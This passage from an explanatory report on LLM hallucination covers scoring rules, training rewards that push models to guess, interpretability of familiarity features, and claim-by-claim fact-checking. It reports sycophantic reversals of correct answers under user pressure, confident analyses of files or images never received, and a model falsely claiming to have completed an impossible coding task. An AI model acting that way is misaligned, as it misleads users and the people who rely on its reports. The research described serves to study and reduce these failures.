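| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For every 100 questions, the check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones. A user would benefit if a wrong answer did more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer did good. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would see it fall from 49% to 42% and reject the check. Accuracy fell for the other three models too.

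When the questions stated the rule, the incentive reversed. The check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, so a developer who wanted the highest score would adopt it in every case.

At zero penalty, abstaining could not earn anything, so the researchers changed the check to have the model choose the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose slightly because the system no longer abstained, but the original check would still have lost points. At a penalty of 1, the check already improved the score when the rule was hidden, from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. Much of the reversal therefore comes from the penalty itself and from adapting the check to the rule.

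Stating the rule had a clearer effect on the models without the check. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of the older o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower before because it abstained on questions it could answer correctly.

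However, the models did not adapt enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the rule. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A user who asks a chatbot to answer only if it is 90% sure can therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but can't rely on it to keep to that threshold.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

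The same results can produce very different hallucination rates, depending on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model didn't answer correctly. Without the check, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 44% of all questions. It either answered wrongly or abstained on 51%, so wrong answers made up 86% of that group. With the check, the rates were 14% of all questions and 24% of those it didn't answer correctly.

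The first rate measures how often someone asking these questions would receive a false answer. The second measures how often the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer, so it comes closer to measuring the model's willingness to abstain. The choice of rate can change which model looks better. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 28% of all questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 30%. But Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever abstained, so wrong answers made up about 97% of its responses that were not right, compared with about 48% for Claude Opus 4.5.

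Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the second rate in a test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

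The results differ widely between developers. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
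| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate counts only the questions it did not answer correctly, so it gave false answers to a smaller share of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is a little over half of the 21% it did not get right, which means that it seldom gave a false answer overall but guessed more often than not when it did not know.

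A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. It gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is 50%. If a new version answers 10 of the abstained questions correctly and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 20/30, or 67%, although the model makes no additional errors. This may explain part of the difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It therefore helps to compare models on accuracy as well as hallucination rate.

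A model that knows less does not necessarily guess more. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates on the test, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues had given a reason to expect this in OpenAI's post. A model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

### What post-training teaches

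Developers also affect guessing directly through the examples and rewards they choose. If the example answers in supervised fine-tuning contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, they may train it to state facts whether or not it has learned them.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share of facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than those it already knew, and its tendency to hallucinate about other facts rose roughly in proportion to how many new ones it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided much of the harm. The study used one older model and short factual questions, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a current chatbot.

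Reinforcement learning can also encourage guessing if the reward is binary (1 for a right answer, 0 for anything else). In a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes responses with rewards above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose that out of eight responses, one is right by luck, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is 1/8, so the lucky guess is above average, while the abstentions are as far below it as the wrong answers. If no response is right, all eight get the same reward, so training doesn't favor abstaining over a wrong answer in that case either.

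Developers often use binary rewards to teach models to reason, because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. *TIAR* (2026), a study of how to train models to abstain, argues that this makes a model better at taking tests but less likely to abstain. Reasoning can prevent some errors, as when DeepSeek-R1 counts letters, but it doesn't determine how often a model guesses. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini reason before answering, but o4-mini abstained on 2.6% of the SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini on 63.2%.

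Training on human ratings may add to the problem because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), it rewards confident responses whether or not they are right. This is plausible where raters can't check an answer and prefer the one that sounds more certain. The change in GPT-4's calibration after reinforcement learning is consistent with this claim, but that measurement did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

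### Training a model to abstain

If rewards can teach a model to guess, different rewards should be able to teach it to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to 2019 work by Godin and colleagues, who gave separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training with a reward of 1 for a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of general factual knowledge, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

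A model could get the full reward here by abstaining on every question. The researchers suggest that the model kept the answers it was confident about because this was the easiest way to raise the reward without changing its behavior much. This outcome may depend on how strongly the training keeps a model close to its earlier behavior. The abstention rate alone also doesn't show how many correct answers the model lost by abstaining.

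Penalizing errors does not automatically solve this. *KARL* (2026) examines a fixed reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of responses to hard questions contain only errors and abstentions. If six responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so each abstention, with a reward of 0, scores well above average. Training therefore keeps making abstention more likely, and the model may come to abstain so much that it can't recover. The same effect occurs whenever the reward for abstaining is higher than the reward for a wrong answer.

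One remedy is to reward abstaining more on questions the model is less likely to answer correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, first estimates the probability p that the model will answer each training question correctly, then sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p. If p is 0.8, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering has an expected reward of 0.8. If p is 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering has an expected reward of 0.3. A further adjustment changes the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely.

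This fixes the break-even point at 50%, which would be too low for a medical question and perhaps too high for a trivia quiz. *TIAR* describes another method, by Wu and colleagues, in which the user states a risk score t between 0 and 1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t. This trains the behavior that the stated scoring rules are meant to test.

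### How well the incentive account holds up

The arithmetic of binary grading is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that test scores determine how developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize these scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. Their experiment shows which system would win on a given score, but they did not observe developers making such choices. They also concede in OpenAI's post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

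Developers can reward abstention in training even if public tests don't. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra faced the same public leaderboards, but their hallucination rates were 4% and 50% respectively. Industry-wide incentives cannot explain a difference this large. Three of the four researchers who proposed the incentive explanation work or have worked at OpenAI. The company chooses its own training rewards, so outside tests can be only part of the cause.

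Recent changes in scoring offer a rough test of whether penalizing wrong answers reduces guessing. The AA-Omniscience benchmark deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and it counts towards a prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By September 2026, OpenAI had reduced its hallucination rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, so the newer model was not simply refusing more questions.

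This fits the incentive account, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to reduce guessing, such as customer complaints. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits it less well. It had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-6 Astra but gained 5 points in the overall ranking, because that ranking combines many abilities and can reward improvements elsewhere. This supports the concern that one hallucination test has little influence beside many accuracy tests.

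The hallucination rate does not count the correct answers a model misses by abstaining. In September, under the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a hallucination rate of 15%, against 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But Argon answered only 50% of questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63%. Their net scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43. A higher penalty for wrong answers would have favored Argon and a lower one GPT-6 Astra, so neither model is better for every purpose. Guessing is sensible when errors are easy to find, as when a programmer can run a suggested fix and discard it if it fails.

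Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false claim about how many people an elevator can carry. They therefore propose stating the penalty instead of looking for one that suits every question. They compare current chatbots to students who are always in an exam and never learn when guessing is inappropriate.

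But users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks about a drug dose won't usually add that a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hidden rules are closer to real use, and that, if the penalties suited each question, such tests could measure whether a model recognizes serious errors.

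Better knowledge would reduce hallucination even if scoring stayed the same, since a model that can search the web needs to guess less often. But Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone can find. A chatbot will still have to either guess at those or say it doesn't know.

The proposed scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reply such as "I would guess 1836, but please check" fits none of these categories well, although it may be more useful than "I don't know" and less misleading than a bare date. Kalai and colleagues say they kept the categories simple on purpose and that tests should also handle hedged answers.

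## What happens inside the model and in the conversation when an answer is invented

Training rewards help explain why chatbots guess, but not why a chatbot declines one question and invents an answer to the next. That depends partly on signals inside the model that track whether a name is familiar, and partly on the conversation, which may include a false assumption in the question, an objection from the user or a file that failed to upload.

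### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer of the network updates. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the hidden state down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, are active only on text about one recognizable subject.

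To find out whether a feature affects the answer, researchers can add it to the hidden state while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × feature direction

The number α sets the strength of the change. This technique is known as steering.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones in Google's Gemma 2 models. The names were of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on the two groups, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation score of 0.85. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose those at the top.

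This gave one feature for known names and one for unknown names, and both worked for all four types. The unknown-name feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, it declined to answer some of them. Adding the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them, while adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly fewer. When they removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply.

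The features came from the base model but also changed how the chatbot behaved, so post-training seems to have put an existing familiarity signal to a new use. The signal also affects recall. In Gemma, components called attention heads copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for famous names.

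### A default of declining

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by following how features activate or inhibit one another. When the model had only to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it named pickleball. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers' account of the difference has four steps:

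1. Any message in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which favor an apology. The model therefore declines by default.
2. An unfamiliar name leaves these features active and strengthens them.
3. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features.
4. With the default switched off, the model produces a plausible answer, whether or not it has learned the fact.

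The fourth step can produce a hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. The guess is plausible because Karpathy is known for work in the same field. His name was familiar enough to weakly activate some of the "known answer" features, but the model did not have the right title. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

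The table shows what happened when the two teams changed these features directly.

| Model | Question | Reply without the change | Change inside the model | Reply with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | About Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist | Declined | Added the known-name feature | Invented details |
| Gemma 2 2B | About a well-known basketball player | Not reported | Added the unknown-name feature | Declined |
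| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declined | Activated "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Inhibited "known answer" features | Sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declined | Activated "known answer" features | Invented an answer |
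| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Gave a paper by other people | Strongly inhibited "known answer" features | Declined |

This helps account for invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly. An author's name may appear in the training text thousands of times and each of their titles far less often, so the model can recognize the author without being able to recall a title.

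The experiments are stronger evidence that these features can change an answer than that they usually determine it. Anthropic's researchers had to use changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as large as the hidden state. The two models also differed, since activating the unknown-name features was enough to make Gemma decline questions about famous people but not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

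### How far the account carries to other models

Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but steering had less effect on these larger models. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the Jordan and Batkin comparison by having Gemma continue a sentence. The model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan, while its top choice for Batkin was "golf", at 12.1%.

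Familiarity signals appear even in very small models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined a family of Polish models. In one with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe (a small classifier trained on internal activity) could separate famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.99. Knowledge of facts depended much more on size, so a small model may recognize many names it can recall little about. The test did not include half-familiar names, which should cause the most trouble.

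Models differ more in whether they decline by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognize names, found that some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident-looking biography. The default can also be fragile. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found, in experiments with a Polish model, that steering could stop the model from declining as easily as it could make it decline.

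It is also harder to train a model to abstain on subjects it half knows. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from those that do not. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 refusals to questions that had led to hallucinations not based on knowledge of the subject. The model then declined 82% of new questions of this type, but only 28% of those where the hallucination drew on such knowledge. Training on examples of the latter type raised that figure only to 33%. The Karpathy answer seems to belong to this type too, which suggests that abstention training will remove inventions about little-known people more easily than inventions about well-known people.

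### Neurons associated with hallucination

Features are patterns across many parts of a network. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked instead for individual neurons, the network's basic units, that are more active when an answer is false. They asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, never declining to answer. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model generated the answer, then trained a classifier with a penalty that limited how many neurons it could use.

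The classifiers needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. On new trivia questions, they identified hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. But on questions about things that do not exist, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43% of the time, less often than the one using random neurons.

To test whether the neurons affect behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. With higher factors, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed misleading text more often, gave up more correct answers when a user objected and complied with more harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this "over-compliance" and suggest that inventing an answer is one form of it. For each increase of 1 in the factor, the compliance rate rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points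 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though some models' rates fell over part of the range.

The same classifiers worked on the corresponding base models, and in most models, post-training changed the selected neurons relatively little. Both findings fit the argument that hallucination begins in pretraining.

Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563, only a little better than guessing, on other subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different neurons. However, their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial text and spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong answer need not contain an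 invented fact, so some of the drop may come from comparing different kinds of error.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. They too could predict hallucinations from a few neurons, but switching those neurons off had little effect. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in Gemma 3 4B, and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in MedGemma 4B. The researchers report that both changes were statistically significant and larger than switching off random neurons would explain. But switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered the trivia score, to 48.2%, so more than half of that fall may have nothing to do with the selected neurons.

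Accuracy is also hard to interpret here because the scoring counted refusals as incorrect. A lower score could mean that the model invented more answers or declined more often. The researchers did not test whether switching the neurons off damaged the model's other abilities.

Of the 22 selected neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined in Gemma 3 4B, the activity of 19 closely tracked that of neurons the classifier had left out. None of the 22 was selected for all three sets of questions. This evidence suggests that the signal is spread across many neurons, not that a small group produces hallucinations. A developer could use the signal as a warning but could not expect to stop hallucinations by deleting a few neurons.

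### False premises and early errors

A user can trigger a hallucination by asking a question that contains a false premise. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, includes 15 ways of writing a false premise into a question. In one example, the question asks for the population of "the Big Apple, the capital of Brazil", and the accompanying passage gives New York's population as 8.5 million. A model that repeats this number gives the right figure for New York but leaves the false statement about Brazil uncorrected.

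The familiarity account suggests why such questions are difficult. "Big Apple" and "Brazil" are both familiar, so neither name should trigger the default to decline, even though the connection between them is wrong. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers another explanation, based on associations between word sequences. A false premise, or a wrong answer repeated earlier in the conversation, makes a related false output more probable. In the paper's example, mentioning "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John".

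Repetition can have this effect even without an argument. *Study*, from University of Arizona News, describes research published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026 that tested seven older models in long conversations containing repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so a user's impression could depend on when the conversation ended.

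The false statement can also come from the chatbot itself, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number and the chatbot begins with "Yes". To give an explanation that fits this answer, the chatbot has to deny that 91 is divisible by 7, although it might correctly say that 7 × 13 is 91 if asked only that.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When shown these false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%, so many of them did not come from missing knowledge. Both models are now old, and newer models can work through a problem before answering. The figures are evidence that a model can make false claims to support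 a wrong answer it has already given, but they should not be read as current error rates.

Anthropic's circuit research found a similar effect when a trick prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin an answer it would normally refuse to give. Once partway through a sentence, the model was very likely to continue, and it began to refuse only when it started a new sentence. The need to stay grammatical and consistent with its earlier words seems to have kept it from refusing sooner. The same may happen with factual answers, although this experiment did not test them.

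### Pressure from the user

UNESCO and University College London (UCL) studied sycophancy about climate science in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026).

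In one part of the study, users repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 models. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in all 15. About 80% of the reversals came after the first objection. Every model eventually agreed with false claims, as IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) also reported, but not necessarily on every question.

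The models had already given the right answers, so missing facts cannot explain these reversals. Gao and colleagues' results suggest a connection with other forms of compliance, since amplifying the same neurons made models more likely to agree with mistaken users and to accept false premises. But the UNESCO and UCL study measured only the models' outputs, so it cannot confirm that these neurons caused the reversals.

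Objections can also lead to better answers. In research described by University of Arizona News, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors on a second try. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore replace a wrong answer with a right one, or the reverse. If the answer changes, the user learns that it was unstable, but not which version is true.

Accuracy also depends on the language of the conversation. The UNESCO and UCL researchers tested five models in 13 languages. Accuracy was above 88% in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese but only 78.3% in Swahili, according to InternetUA. A chatbot can therefore answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

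### Missing or misleading documents

A search can find a relevant passage that doesn't contain the answer. In one example from *RefusalBench*, the question is which university a group worked with, but the passage mentions only "a leading research university". In another, the question is which company Apex acquired, but the passage mentions only that Apex announced an acquisition. In both cases, the chatbot should say that the information is missing. If it names a plausible university or company instead, it has invented the answer.

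A passage can also contain a wrong answer, such as the false statements about Marie Curie that Gao and colleagues used as misleading text. A model that repeats such a statement is faithful to the document but factually wrong.

A model may misjudge what a document supports, even when the document is relevant and its evidence is sound. In the UNESCO and UCL study, the best models answered 88–96% of basic climate questions correctly. When models had to judge whether evidence supported a scientific claim, the best scores were 71–77%. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of adding a document.

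Sometimes a user's document never reaches the model. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a long file may exceed the model's limit, and a link may lead only to a login page. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that credits Claude as its writer, explains that software may pass an empty or incomplete file to the model without an error message. The model can then generate a typical analysis from the user's request, the filename and its training.

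The essay also reports a test in which OpenAI removed images from prompts that asked about them. o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. A missing image therefore does not always lead to an invented answer, and training can make a model much more likely to report that something is missing. But the improvement may not extend to other impossible tasks. In an outside test that the essay cites, the later GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

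### Finding the likely cause

A user can often narrow down the cause of a false answer by changing one thing at a time. It is best to check first that the model received the documents, because rewording the question cannot supply a missing file. Each test needs to be run several times, each time in a new conversation, because random sampling alone can change an answer.

| Change | Result | Likely cause | What remains undecided |
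|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an exact sentence from the file and search for it in the original | The sentence is not there | A missing or incomplete file | Whether the upload, the text extraction or the model failed |
| Paste the relevant passage into the prompt | The answer becomes correct | Retrieval missed the passage | Whether the model would follow a false passage just as readily |
| Repeat the original question without the earlier conversation | The correct answer returns | User pressure or an earlier error | Which of the two caused the change |
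| Ask whether the person, event or object exists | The model says it does not | A false premise | Whether the model can be trusted when it says yes |
| Ask for the working before the answer | The answer changes | An early error that later sentences defended | Whether the extra working supplied a missing step |
| Replace the name with an invented one | The model declines the invented name but still answers about the real one | A half-familiar name | Whether the model has learned the fact, since a true answer would give the same result |
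| Ask in another language | The answer becomes correct | Weaker performance in the first language | Whether the translation also changed the question |
| Lower the temperature | The answers stop varying | Chance in sampling | Whether the remaining answer is true |

A "yes" is weak evidence in the fourth test. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various unknown names, the model favored "yes" even without steering. In the test with an invented name, a model that answers confidently about both names probably has a weak tendency to decline by default.

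Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test, described in a later section, varies the wording and settings more systematically. If a false answer remains after every change, the model may have learned the error from its training text, or the tests may not have included the wording that would remove it. A consistent answer can also be true, so the user still has to check it against a source outside the conversation.

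## Detecting false claims by checking them against sources

The most direct way to find a false statement is to compare it with a reliable source. A long answer can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. Researchers therefore break the answer into claims, look for evidence about each one and combine the results. A language model or a person with a search engine can carry out every step.

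### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "She studied in Copenhagen and graduated in 1894" contains two.
2. Restore the context that each claim needs, for example by replacing "she" with a name and "three years later" with a year.
3. Set aside whatever cannot be true or false, such as opinions and advice.
4. Search the web, a database or a supplied document for evidence.
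5. Judge each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Calculate a score for the answer.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that changes the order by removing uncheckable material first, then restoring context, and splitting the sentences last. If the context doesn't settle what an ambiguous sentence means, Claimify drops the sentence. In the paper's tests, 99% of the claims it extracted followed from their source sentences.

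Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of Clara Voss, an invented engineer. The table shows each sentence and the result of checking each of the biography's 20 claims.

| Sentence | Supported | Contradicted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Voss was a Danish bridge engineer. | Danish; bridge engineer | | |
| She was born in Aarhus in 1871 to a shipbuilder. | Aarhus; 1871 | | a parent built ships |
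| She studied in Copenhagen, graduated in 1894 and joined a railway company. | Copenhagen; railway company | graduated in 1894 (it was 1896) | |
| She designed the Lindholm Bridge, which opened in 1903 and spanned 140 meters. | designed the bridge; opened in 1903 | 140 meters (it was 114) | |
| It was her most beautiful work. | | | |
| Three years later she moved to Hamburg, where she married the architect Otto Brandt. | moved to Hamburg in 1906; married Brandt; Brandt was an architect | | the wedding was in Hamburg |
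| They had two children, and she taught at the city's technical college. | | | two children; taught at the college |
| She won a national medal in 1921 and died in 1938. | won the medal | in 1921 (it was 1912) | died in 1938 |

The fifth sentence is an opinion, so it contributes no claims. Of the 20 claims, 12 are supported, 3 are contradicted and 5 are not found. The score depends heavily on how the tester counts the five that are not found.

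| Treatment of "not found" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 12/20 | 60% |
| Leave out | 12/15 | 80% |
| Count as true | 17/20 | 85% |

None of these has to match the real share of true claims. Suppose offline parish records confirm three of the five missing claims and refute the other two. Then 75% of the biography's claims would be true. A detector that flagged both the contradicted and the missing claims would catch all five false ones, but three of its eight flags would be wrong, so its precision would be 62.5%. If it flagged only the contradicted claims, its precision would be 100% and its recall 60%. Flagging both kinds suits a medical leaflet, where someone will look into every flag, better than a tool that interrupts ordinary users.

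Padding can also raise the percentage of supported claims. Adding five safe claims, such as "Voss was a woman" and "Hamburg is in Germany", would raise the strict score from 60% to 68% without correcting anything.

### Checking against the web

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the claim-by-claim score in *FActScore*. They asked chatbots for biographies, split the replies into short statements of one piece of information each, and checked these against Wikipedia. A statement that Wikipedia did not support counted against the chatbot, as in the strict rule above. ChatGPT scored 58%, a result that is now only of historical interest.

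Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic checker from a search program and a language model. The best version estimated a chatbot's overall score to within 2 percentage points of the human figure. However, the overall score can be close even when individual judgments are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If a checker wrongly accepted two of Voss's claims and wrongly rejected two others, it would still give a score of 60% despite misjudging a fifth of the biography. The automatic score is therefore better for comparing chatbots than for deciding which sentences to delete.

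Wikipedia has no article on most people and subjects, so *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with Google Search. Its system, SAFE, uses a language model to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, check that it is relevant to the question, run several searches in turn and then decide whether the results support it. SAFE cost about 19 cents per answer.

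SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims from the FActScore study. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the annotators, it judged about 93% of the claims correctly (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76). This is an upper estimate, because both could have been wrong about the same claim. The comparison also favored SAFE, since the annotators had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web.

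Even a checker that is 93% accurate is likely to misjudge some claims in a long answer. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge all 20 of Voss's claims correctly only about 23% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also addressed short answers. An answer with only two claims, both supported, gets a perfect score for precision but gives the user almost no information. Their measure, F1@K, combines precision (the share of claims that are supported) with a second share, the number of supported claims divided by K, where K is the number of claims a user would want. The second share is capped at 100%. F1@K is twice the product of the two shares divided by their sum. With K set at 20, the Voss biography scores 60% on both shares and so 60% overall. The two-claim answer scores 100% on precision and 10% on the second share, which gives 18% overall.

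Later systems mostly tried to avoid unnecessary work. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could verify, so it skips advice and personal experience. But it calls a language model separately for each step and can take more than 100 seconds per answer. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model with 8 billion parameters that reads the answer and the search results together, then lists and judges all the claims in one pass. It was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 when ranking whole chatbots but at 0.80 for individual answers, so, as with FActScore, the faster version is more reliable for averages than for a single answer.

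### Checking against a supplied document

When the chatbot has summarized a report or answered from retrieved passages, the checker can skip the web search and only decide whether the document supports each claim. This tests faithfulness to the document rather than factuality. Researchers call this kind of support entailment, meaning that anyone who accepts the text should also accept the claim.

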